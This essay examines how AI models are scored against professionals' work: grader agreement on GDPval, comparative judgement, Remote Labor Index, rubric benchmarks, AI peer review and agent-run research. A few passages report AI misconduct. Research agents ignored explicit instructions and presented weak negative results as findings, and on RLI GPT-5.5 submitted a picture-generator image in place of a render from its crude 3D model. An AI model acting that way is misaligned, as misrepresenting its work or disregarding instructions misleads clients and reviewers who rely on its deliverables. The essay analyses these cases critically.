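The experiment in which other experts re-examined GPT-5's losses gives a rough check on the 71% agreement rate. Two graders who agree 71% of the time disagree 29% of the time, and in half of those disagreements, or 14.5% of all comparisons, the first grader should prefer the human and the second the model. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so a second grader should prefer the model in 14.5/61, or 24%, of its losses. The experts who re-examined the losses preferred the model's version in 23% of their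 ratings.

The second opinion can be wrong too, so that 23% isn't the share of losses that were mistakes. If the error model holds, only about 10% of GPT-5's losses should have been wins, and about 30% of its wins should have been losses. The wins contain more mistakes because the human's version was usually better, which gave graders more chances to wrongly favour the model.

This error model is too simple in at least one respect. If graders always erred 18% of the time, an AI model whose work was always worse would still win 18% of its comparisons, and one whose work was always better would win only 82%. GPT-4o's score of 12.5% and GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% both fall outside that range. Ties and possible changes in grading complicate the GPT-5.5 figure, but GPT-4o's result shows that graders must err less often when one deliverable is plainly worse. Applying the same correction to every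 AI model is therefore crude, and probably adjusts the scores of very weak and very strong ones too much.

The agreement rate also reveals only the errors that graders make separately. A mistake they share, such as preferring the longer document when it is worse, raises the rate.

Experts can disagree on scores and still agree on which side is better. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), agreement between raters was moderate, with an intraclass correlation (the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated) of 0.57. Yet all four raters scored the AI above the humans on every dimension shown, and leaving out any one rater did not change the result.

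In a small trial, experts can differ from each other by more than the systems they are grading. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), the two experts' ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, while the two kinds of AI system differed by only 0.39. GDPval's headline score is closer to the audiologists' case because it uses 1,980 comparisons per model, but the score for an occupation with five tasks is much more vulnerable to disagreement between experts.

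Any correction of this kind needs a current agreement rate. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a gain of 6.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. The article gives no agreement figure, so readers can't judge how much grading errors may have shrunk or enlarged that gain.

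### If there is no single right verdict

All of this assumes that one deliverable in each pair is better than the other. Professionals may instead weigh accuracy, completeness and appearance in different but equally defensible ways, so two graders can disagree without either making an error.

Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to mental health prompts on eight factors. The psychiatrists shared a detailed rubric and had a 90-minute session to align their scoring. Their agreement was still low, with intraclass correlations from 0.087 to 0.295, and they disagreed more on suicide and self-harm than on attention disorders.

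The differences followed a pattern. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 for how well they acknowledged an AI's limits. Psychiatrist A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A required only that the response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. A gave priority to safety, B to whether a person would keep seeking help, and C to cultural context. The team argues that averaging their scores produces a compromise that matches nobody's clinical judgement.

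The interviews make it hard to dismiss the disagreement as carelessness. But the team deliberately chose three psychiatrists with different orientations, so the study shows that such differences can exist but not how common they are. Its treatment of harm is also confusing, because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor but later read C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw more danger.

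There is plenty of evidence from medicine that professionals disagree even when no AI is involved. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, in which chance-corrected agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the condition. A diagnosis has more of a right answer than a choice between two memos. A corrected agreement of 0.3 to 0.4 would be in the lower part of that range.

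If experts' standards differ legitimately, a GDPval score needs no correction. For each deliverable, some share of the profession would prefer the model's version, and the win rate estimates the average of those shares. GPT-5's 39% would then mean that a randomly chosen professional would judge the model's version at least as good as the human expert's 39% of the time. That figure would be of little use to a particular employer, who has one set of standards rather than the profession's average.

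The agreement rate can't show which account is right, because both can produce the same verdicts. OpenAI could find out more by giving graders some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. Graders who make random errors at the rate calculated above would reverse themselves about 29% of the time, while graders with firm but different standards would repeat their verdicts. Letting two graders who disagree discuss the pair would also help. If one says "I missed that the totals don't add up", the disagreement came from an error. If both keep their verdicts after seeing the same facts, it probably didn't.

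Each account is probably true of some tasks. Graders may disagree because one of them made an error, such as missing a wrong total, or because one of them prefers short reports. GPT-5's true rate is roughly 33% under one assumption and 39% under the other, a gap of about six points. For a score above 70%, the corrected and uncorrected figures differ by more than 10 points.

### What schools learned from comparing essays

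Much of the psychiatrists' disagreement came from how strictly they scored. If a lenient marker gives two essays 8 and 7 and a strict marker gives them 5 and 4, they disagree about both marks but agree that the first essay is better. The main argument for comparison over marking, which predates AI by decades, is that comparison records this agreement without the difference in strictness.

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of an item's quality varies from one occasion to the next. The closer two items are, the more often the weaker one makes the better impression. A common modern version gives each item a quality score and predicts the outcome from the difference between them:

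probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *a* and *b* are the two quality scores. Agreement between two judges follows from the same formula:

| Difference in quality | Better item wins | Two judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

The judges are equally skilled in every row. Their agreement rises only because the items are further apart, as one would expect when graders compare GPT-4o's work with an expert's. The formula also removes the need to assume a fixed 18% error rate. An agreement rate of 71% might come from careless graders, or equally from careful graders judging a mix of easy and very close comparisons.

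Schools and exam boards use this idea to mark work that is hard to score with a mark scheme. Whitehouse and Pollitt, in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, describe a system in which judges view two candidates' work in a web browser and choose the better one. The system then estimates a quality score for each piece from all the decisions and ranks the pieces. In the adaptive form, software uses the results so far to choose the next pairs, so that judges spend less time on pairs where the better piece is obvious.

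Supporters reported reliabilities above 0.9, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for conventional marking. The usual statistic, scale separation reliability, is the share of the spread in estimated scores that doesn't come from estimation error:

reliability = (variance of estimated scores − average squared standard error) / variance of estimated scores

Critics suspected that adaptive pairing inflated this figure, and *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) was among the papers that examined this. If an average essay wins its first few comparisons by luck, the software pairs it with other apparent winners, so it rarely meets the ordinary essays that might bring its score back down. The scores then spread out more than the essays' real quality does, and the formula counts the extra spread as reliability. Even *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement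 (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, which is sympathetic to the method, acknowledges that researchers found a problem with the adaptive part under certain conditions. A non-adaptive exercise produced a reliability of only 0.72, lower than that of an adaptive one, but its scale correlated slightly better with outside measures, so the higher coefficient did not mean better measurement.

Comparison itself remained credible despite the dispute. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that scale separation reliability can be used as a measure of agreement between raters if researchers require at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. They also found that ten comparisons per piece of work are generally enough. They note that researchers can instead check split-halves reliability by dividing the judges into two groups and seeing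 whether both produce the same scale.

GDPval avoids the adaptive problem, because every deliverable faces the same human reference whatever the earlier verdicts were. But each deliverable gets only three verdicts. A standard formula, Spearman–Brown, predicts the reliability of an average over *k* graders from the reliability *r* of one:

reliability of *k* graders = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If we treat the corrected agreement of 0.40 as *r*, three graders reach a reliability of 0.67, and it would take six to reach 0.8. If *r* is 0.3, it would take ten. Three verdicts are therefore too few to say with much confidence that the model beat the expert on a particular piece of work.

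Disagreement affects a model's overall score less, since separate disagreements largely average out over 220 tasks. The agreement rate also supports a slightly smaller margin of error for that score. Verdicts on different attempts at a task should agree less than verdicts on the same attempt, so their correlation is probably no higher than about 0.4. At that value, the standard error for a score near 50% is 2.3 points for the whole gold subset and 15 points for a single occupation.

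## Is work that experts prefer good enough to use?

A grader can pick the better of two budgets without deciding whether a finance director could send either one out. In these invented cases, quality runs from 0 to 10 and the client accepts anything rated 6 or more:

| Human's budget | Model's budget | Grader prefers | Can the client use the model's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | Human's | Yes |
| 9 | 2 | Human's | No |
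| 5 | 5.5 | Model's | No |
| 7 | 9 | Model's | Yes |

The first two rows count equally as losses, although one budget is nearly as good as the expert's and the other is worthless. The client would have to reject both budgets in the third row, but it still counts as a win, the same as the fourth.

A model's deliverable can be better than an expert's and still be unusable. It is reasonable to treat a win as a sign of usable work, but doing so assumes that the expert's version was acceptable and that a better version can't contain a disqualifying fault. The second assumption is often false. For example, a budget can be clearer, more detailed and better laid out than its rival but leave out three months of payroll. A grader weighing all its merits might prefer it, but the director can't use it until somebody corrects it.

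### Who made the human version

GDPval's human reference deliverables come from the task writers, who based them on their own past work and had 14 years of experience on average. Patwardhan and colleagues paid them by the hour, which gave them no reason to rush, though occasional bonuses for completing more work could have given them one. Reviewers flagged low-effort submissions, and the gold subset excludes tasks that failed the team's quality thresholds.

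The result may still differ from what a client once accepted. Contributors had to leave out personal and confidential details, and they replaced any that reviewers found with realistic fictional data. They could easily change a name or figure in one file but not in another, making the files inconsistent. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared three tests for the research group Epoch AI. They found the public samples generally reasonable but worried that poorly motivated task writers might leave out some of the nuance of real work.

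*Remote Labor Index*, the test built from freelance projects, instead took most of its human versions from existing work samples, which its team bought from freelancers for $41 each on average. The freelancers had already done the work for clients, at a typical price of $200, so they had the ordinary incentive to get paid and hired again. The test's leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, describes the samples as professionally accepted work.

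Patwardhan and colleagues publish no error rate for GDPval's human deliverables. Professionals rated the overall quality of the gold tasks at 4.47 out of 5 on average, and no task fell below 3.18, but these ratings don't show how many of the experts' spreadsheets had a wrong total. The team could have found out by having other experts rate the human deliverables for fitness for use, as it did with some of the model's deliverables.

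### What experts thought of GPT-5's losses

When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing deliverables, they put each into one of four categories:

- *Catastrophic*: harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.
- *Bad*: unfit for use but not dangerous, such as an irrelevant or incoherent answer.
- *Acceptable but subpar*: usable, although the human's version was stronger.
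- *Model better*: the second expert disagreed with the original grader.

About 3% of the ratings were catastrophic and another 26% were bad. In 23% the second expert preferred the model's version, which leaves about 48% for "acceptable but subpar". GPT-5 lost 61.2% of its comparisons, so multiplying each share by 0.612 gives its share of all GPT-5's deliverables:

| Outcome | Share of losses | Share of all deliverables |
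|---|---|---|
| Lost, catastrophic | 3% | 1.8% |
| Lost, bad | 26% | 15.9% |
| Lost, acceptable but subpar | 48% | 29.4% |
| Lost, but second expert preferred it | 23% | 14.1% |
| Won or tied, not re-examined | – | 38.8% |

Experts therefore judged about 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables unfit for use. Another 43.5% lost their comparisons, but the second expert considered them usable. That group was larger than the wins and ties combined. GPT-5's headline score of 38.8% understated how often its work would satisfy a manager who only needs something adequate.

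Even at a 1.8% rate of catastrophic work, a department that used 50 deliverables without checking them would have about a 60% chance (1 − 0.982⁵⁰) of at least one catastrophe, if each carried that risk independently. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how serious the catastrophe would be. The team's examples include both insulting a customer and giving the wrong diagnosis.

The four categories also have no clear place for a sound twelve-page report with one wrong total, which is probably a common kind of failure. The examples of "bad" work are rambling nonsense and answers that miss the point, while "acceptable" work could be used as it stands. Some raters may have called such a report acceptable because the error is quick to fix, and others bad because nobody should send it out. The raters also evidently knew that the deliverable had lost, since one of their options was to disagree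 with the original grader, and this may have made them look harder for faults.

### What the wins could hide

Nobody re-rated the 38.8% of GPT-5's deliverables that won or tied. If all of those were usable, 18% of its work was unfit. If they were unfit as often as the losses, the figure would be 29%. The true figure is probably closer to 18%, because graders had already judged the wins and ties at least as good as an expert's work, but some of those judgments must have been wrong.

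The unexamined part grows as models improve. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons, so repeating the exercise on its losses would cover only 15% of its work. At that point the headline score could even overstate how much of the work is usable. Call the win-or-tie rate *w* and the share of wins and ties that are unfit *u*, and suppose that 71% of losses are usable, as for GPT-5. Then:

usable share = *w*(1 − *u*) + 0.71(1 − *w*)

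The usable share falls below the headline score once *u* is larger than 0.71(1 − *w*)/*w*. The table applies this to three models:

| Model | Win-or-tie rate | Usable losses, as a share of all work | Unfit share of wins and ties at which the score overstates usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 43.5% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 20.7% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 10.7% | 13% |

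GPT-5's score understated its usability, no matter how many of its wins were unfit to use. GPT-5.5's score would overstate its usability if just over one in eight of its wins and ties were unfit. The newer models' losses may be milder or more serious than GPT-5's, so the last column is only a guide. But the reassuring result of the 2025 re-rating doesn't carry over to a model that usually wins. For such a model, it makes more sense to re-rate a sample of the wins.

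### Would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* comes closer to asking this directly. Each of its 240 projects has a brief, input files and a professional's deliverable, and the work ranges from product animations to architectural drawings. Evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and give it one of three scores:

1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's version, or is of much lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
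2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's version.

Three people evaluate each deliverable and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. The team first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work, particularly in design, could satisfy every line and still look unprofessional.

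*Remote Labor Index* presents the automation rate as a measure of absolute success, but its scoring scale compares each deliverable with the professional's version. A deliverable that is acceptable but slightly weaker than the professional's has no obvious score, and experts judged almost half of GPT-5's losses on GDPval to be of this kind. Evaluators who follow the wording strictly will give such work a 1, so the automation rate may miss some work that clients would pay for.

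When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, so it had succeeded mainly on cheaper work. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of AI deliverables, incomplete work in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

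Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. By October 2026, Scale Labs' leaderboards showed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project. Some of the rise came from giving agents more time and resources. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first round had one hour per project and little relevant software. By the time Fable 5 was tested, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized their drafts.

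The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval. As with the weakest models on GDPval, agreement is easy when nearly everything fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree on 94.2% of them. The low launch scores are still believable, because evaluators could hardly have agreed so often without rejecting nearly everything. But the agreement rate doesn't show whether they could pick out the few good deliverables. For that, it matters more that the team audited every AI deliverable that evaluators had marked as successful.

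### A stricter test or harder tasks?

The same model can look close to replacing professionals on one test and almost useless on the other:

| Model | GDPval win-or-tie rate | RLI automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

(RLI is *Remote Labor Index*. The settings for the two tests differed, and GPT-5.2 ran at medium effort on RLI.)

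GDPval and RLI use similar standards, so their results don't show that experts prefer work no client would accept. Both percentages measure how often an evaluator found the AI's work at least as good as a professional's, and the RLI team equates its automation rate with the probability of a win or tie against the human. If anything, judging only whether work is acceptable should give higher scores than GDPval's comparison, because most of GPT-5's losing deliverables were usable.

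RLI's majority vote also explains little of the gap between the two scores. If each of three graders independently favoured a model's work with probability *p*, the majority would favour it with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. That would lower GPT-5's 38.8% on GDPval to about 33%, still far above its 1.7% on RLI.

Other differences in judging may contribute more. RLI's team tells evaluators to think as a reasonable client would, while Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how GDPval's team encourages graders to do the same. A grader who imagines paying for the work might judge amateurish drawings more harshly. But only an enormous difference in attitude could turn 84.9% into 6.3%, so most of the gap must come from the projects and the tools available for them.

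Agents probably struggle with RLI more because of the type of work than the length of the projects. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, while RLI is heavy on 3D models, video, design and music. The few RLI projects that agents completed at launch included report writing and code for interactive charts, which are much closer to GDPval's material. RLI projects are also longer, with a median of 11.5 hours compared with 5 for GDPval's gold subset, but success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length when the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional.

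To measure how much the standard contributes, RLI's evaluators could apply their three-point scale to GDPval deliverables that GDPval's graders have already judged. The tasks and files would be identical, so any difference in the scores would come from the judging.

### Scoring the work against a list of criteria

Rubric evaluations don't use a human version for comparison. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, grades responses to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by 262 physicians. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score at launch, at 60%. Scale AI's Professional Reasoning Benchmark, or PRBench, covers finance and law with 1,100 questions from 182 professionals. Each question has 10 to 30 criteria worth between −10 and +10 points, and an AI judge checks which ones an answer meets.

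The negative criteria are meant to stop an answer's strengths from hiding a dangerous error. Suppose a legal answer earns 60 of 70 possible points but loses 10 for giving the client the wrong deadline for filing a claim. It would score 50 out of 70, or 71%, but would still be unsafe to use, since a client who follows it may lose the right to sue. A rubric can state an absolute standard for each criterion without setting one for the whole answer. To set a standard for the whole answer, its designers have to choose a pass mark or name some criteria that an answer must meet.

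PRBench shows unusually clearly how much the difficulty of the questions affects scores. At launch, GPT-5 scored 39% on the hard half of the finance questions. It scored 51.3% on the later finance leaderboard, which appears to cover the full set. That would put its score on the easier half at about 64%. The type of rubric and the judge were the same, so the choice of questions alone moved the score by about 25 points. A low score on a professional test therefore doesn't prove that its standard is strict.

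Scale AI's PRBench finance leaderboard lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 46.3%, five points below GPT-5. On GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74.1% of comparisons, while GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%. The difference in format surely explains part of this, since GDPval tests finished files and PRBench tests written answers. OpenAI may have made its model much better at producing spreadsheets and slide decks without making its financial advice more complete. Shorter answers may also meet fewer criteria without being worse. Whatever the reason, a large gain in expert preference on GDPval didn't come with a gain on PRBench's expert-written finance tasks. By October 2026, the best PRBench scores were 59.5% in finance and 61.6% in law, both by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

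A third rubric test, APEX-Agents, comes from the data company Mercor. It has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, set among files that are mostly irrelevant. An AI judge checks the results against lists of facts. According to Brand and Burnham, the tasks take experts only about two hours, yet the top score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The low score is again partly by design, because the task writers used AI models to make the tasks harder. APEX-Agents may therefore understate how well models would do on a banker's ordinary two-hour jobs, while GDPval may overstate it because its requests are tidy.

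### Better reviews with more mistakes

Evaluators can also examine work piece by piece to judge whether it is usable. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this for peer review, in which scientists criticize a paper before a journal publishes it. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours examining 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from AI models.

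The scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they judged whether it mattered, and if it mattered at least a little, whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On the three tests combined, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as the top-rated human reviewer.

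The AI models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but scored well because their correct ones were more often important and well supported. The headline "AI beats the best human reviewer" would be accurate but would hide this trade-off. It would suit an editor who could dismiss the wrong criticisms at a glance, but not a young researcher who spends a month on an experiment to answer a mistaken objection.

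The comparison also favours short lists of criticisms. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms and averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. A human who raises three serious problems and six trivial ones gets a lower average than a model that raises only the three serious ones, although both reviews are equally informative about the serious problems. If the combined score is the share of criticisms that passed all three tests, GPT-5.2 made about 2.5 good criticisms per paper, and a human with a 48.2% score and a review of average length would have made about 4.2.

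The team used the scientists' comments to identify 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers didn't share. Three of them caused most of the incorrect criticisms: a poor grasp of a subfield's usual methods, losing track of material across a long paper and its supplements, and exaggerating minor issues. Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two humans, so a second model contributes less than a second person. About a quarter of the AI's criticisms were ones that no human had made. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* concludes that the models should work alongside human reviewers and not replace them, a more cautious conclusion than one might draw from the 60.0% alone.

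### When the original authors reviewed the AI's research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a much harder task and used a real acceptance standard. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and access to powerful computers to write a paper worthy of a top conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission.

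The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had managed all the engineering, including debugging their computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and their literature surveys impressed the reviewers. Their initial hypotheses also resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned those hypotheses within hours, after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. One reviewer described drawing a general conclusion from a few failed attempts as "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

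Kirgis and colleagues group the failures into five types:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable answer requires.
- They responded to criticism of the research design by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study.
- They didn't return to more promising directions after reaching a dead end.
- They used less than half of the money available for the model, although their papers fell short of their own standard.
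- They ignored explicit instructions, including the page limit, which alone would have disqualified both papers.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been too strict. Two things suggest that their strictness didn't decide the outcome. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the same objections, although it might have rejected good papers too. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways. Still, two papers are a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the AI might have done better on less creative research questions.

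The peer-review study's reviewing agent became a free service, and the research agents consulted it along with other tools. The reviews they received were mostly harsh, but the Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Models could thus produce useful criticism of research and fail to act on it, which helps explain how AI can do well as a reviewer of papers and badly as an author.

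A pairwise comparison would have recorded two losses to the original papers, even if the two papers had been nearly as good. The reviews distinguish the engineering, which somebody could already delegate, from the choice of experiments, which still needed a researcher. That distinction is more useful to an employer deciding how to use a model than knowing which paper the reviewers preferred.

### Faults that only show in use

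Even careful reviewers judge a deliverable before anyone relies on it. One RLI project required a floor plan and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive image, but made it with a picture generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was crude and malformed. The Center for AI Safety points out that catching this requires opening the 3D project and inspecting the geometry. A client who looked only at the picture would approve it and discover the problem later, perhaps when the builder asked for a view from the other side.

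Many office documents could have faults of this kind. A spreadsheet may give the right total today but go wrong when the figures change next month, because someone typed in a number where a formula should be. A contract clause may look normal until the parties disagree about it. The golf club's booking procedure may read well but fail the first time a guest wants to change a reservation. Scale AI reports that models on PRBench often reached correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. This poses a similar risk, because a colleague who reuses the reasoning for another case may get a wrong answer.

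How many faults survive depends on how common they are and how well reviewers detect them. If a share *f* of deliverables has a serious fault and reviewers catch a share *d* of those, then among the deliverables they approve:

share with a hidden fault = *f*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *fd*)

If 20% of deliverables were faulty and reviewers caught 70% of those, 7% of the approved work would still be faulty. If reviewers caught only 30%, 15% of the approved work would be faulty. RLI's evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each deliverable, which is enough to notice a truncated video but not to test a 3D model or a web application through a week of normal use.

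Human work has hidden faults too, and an AI deliverable with a 7% risk of such faults would be better than an expert's with a 10% risk. These evaluations can't compare those risks because they don't track either version after grading. RLI also excludes work whose quality takes time to show, such as search engine optimization, where a website may take time to rise in the rankings.

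## What does a fully specified, one-shot task leave out?

GDPval's graders don't see what happens when somebody relies on a document, or most of what happens before anyone starts writing it. In the golf club task, somebody had already decided that the concierges needed a written procedure. The table follows that work from beginning to end, with invented examples.

| Part of the work | What it might involve at the golf club | Who does it in GDPval |
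|---|---|---|
| Working out what is wanted | Choosing between a written procedure, a training session and simpler software | The task writer |
| Finding the facts | Watching colleagues make a booking | The task writer |
| Asking questions | Checking with the membership office who is eligible | Nobody |
| Producing the document | Turning the notes and screenshots into a PDF | The model and the human expert |
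| Noticing problems nobody mentioned | Spotting that the software accepts double bookings | Either, if they think of it |
| Revising after feedback | Rewriting a step that confused the first person to try it | Possibly the human expert |
| Answering for the result | Finding another house for a guest whose booking went wrong | Nobody |

The human expert may have had more than one try, because reviews of each task could lead to changes in the expert's deliverable as well as the request. A client or manager may also have asked for changes when the expert first did the work. The model had to submit its work without a reviewer's comments, and to that extent the one-shot format holds back the model more than the human.

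### What a clear request settles

Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts judged 89% of the gold tasks to be as clearly specified as real requests, 8.28% to be underspecified, and 2.66% to be overspecified. Epoch AI accordingly describes GDPval as a measure of performance on "well-specified tasks".

Clear requests make the comparison fairer. If the club had asked only for "something to help with hale club bookings", the human might have written a twelve-page manual and the model a one-page checklist. A grader would then have to decide which the club needed before judging which was better done. The actual request specifies the type of document, its format, its readers and the two source files, so the human and the model attempt the same task.

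But an employer often pays an experienced person to make those choices. An analyst who has to explain a fall in sales must decide whether to look at prices, stock levels or a rival's new shop. If the manager instead asks for a chart of sales before and after the price rise, using the attached spreadsheet, the manager has already made the diagnosis and the analyst only has to make the chart.

Many real requests are like the second one, especially when a senior person delegates to a junior one, so the experts' ratings are believable. They show that GDPval resembles delegated work. A high win rate on such work is good evidence of how well a model can do the job of the person who receives the request, but much weaker evidence of how well it can do the job of the person who wrote it.

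### Taking the directions away

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the directions matter by shortening the requests. The new versions averaged 42% of the original length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The shorter requests left out details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 then did the tasks, and human experts graded its deliverables.

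GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, and the team reports that it struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The paper plots the drop but doesn't give its size in the text. The team ran this experiment on an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates can't be compared with GPT-5's 38.8% in the main results.

The details left out of the request test different abilities. Data that the request no longer points to are still in the files, so a model that misses them has searched badly. Choosing a method takes professional judgement. A model can only guess a formatting preference that the client never mentions. One win rate covers all of these, so GPT-5 may have lost because it misunderstood the work or because it guessed wrong about the layout.

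Another problem is that the paper doesn't describe any experts redoing the tasks from the shortened requests. If graders used the original human versions, they were comparing GPT-5's work with that of people who had the full request. An expert who had only the short request would probably have lost some of those comparisons too. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 depended on the directions, but not that it depended on them more than a professional would.

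### Searching the whole office

Later tests include the missing context, but it has to be found among other material. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced one with 91 tasks across four simulated projects, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. The projects contain nearly 2,000 source files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. A single task can involve hundreds of files, and some contradict each other, as they would in a real office.

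AI judges check each deliverable against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. They also compare it with another model's deliverable, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. Artificial Analysis combines the three results into an Elo rating. There is no deliverable from a human professional, so the rating only compares models with each other.

At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on 3% of tasks, or about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. A later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, includes models released in November 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is first with an Elo rating of 1811 and Claude Opus 5.5 is second with 1796, a gap within the margin of error. Both would probably meet every criterion on more than 3% of tasks, but an Elo rating can't show on how many.

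Comparing criteria within the test gives a better idea of how much the need for context lowers performance. Artificial Analysis worked out how many files a model must read to meet each criterion. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that depended only on the request, and about 40% of those that depended on five or more files. Both groups had the same kind of judging, so the 15-point gap is a rough estimate of how much having to find and combine sources lowers performance. It may be too high, because a criterion that draws on five files probably also needs harder analysis.

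Weaker models' scores fell more than stronger models' as the number of files grew. GDPval supplies all the context, so it may make weaker models look closer to the best ones than they would be in an office. But context can't fully explain the low scores, since the stronger models failed about 45% of the criteria even when the request contained everything they needed.

Stronger models' failures are also harder to notice. Weaker models often overlooked relevant files or submitted something unusable, while stronger ones "fail more quietly," as The Decoder puts it, meeting the obvious requirements but missing details that only become clear when several sources are read together. A manager who hasn't read the same emails could easily approve such work.

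AA-Briefcase makes the agent search for facts, which fully specified tasks leave out, but it still omits conversation with colleagues. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the agent can't contact the user and must record any assumptions when it submits its work. It also receives the exact file names of the deliverables. Later tasks in a project can start from the same standard versions of earlier work for every model, so a model's earlier mistakes don't have to carry over.

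### A deadline nobody asked about

In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Under the usual US rules, people who have lived in a home for at least two of the five years before they sell it can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax. Anna would qualify on either date, but she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the exclusion if the sale were delayed long enough.

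GPT-6 Astra did not identify that deadline in any of its five attempts, while Claude Opus identified it every time. A letter that compares only the two dates answers Anna's question and would look complete to most readers. Whether a grader in a pairwise comparison penalized it might depend on the other letter. The grader would see the omission at once if the human expert's letter mentioned the deadline, but would otherwise have to think of the deadline unprompted.

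The test has 50 assignments in eight areas of tax, with 1,789 files in all and a median of 30 per assignment. Tax experts wrote the assignments and the grading criteria, and an attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. In one assignment, the client believes his industrial silo-services company operates only in Alabama, but a dispatch log shows its crews working in five states, which could affect where the company owes tax.

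Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed on 10.8% of its attempts, the highest rate, followed by Fable 5.1 on 9.6% and Opus 5.5 on 9.2%. If each model made five attempts at every assignment, as in Anna's case, those rates amount to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250. A different set of assignments could easily change the order. Without knowing how often tax advisers pass, a reader can't judge how far 10.8% is below their standard.

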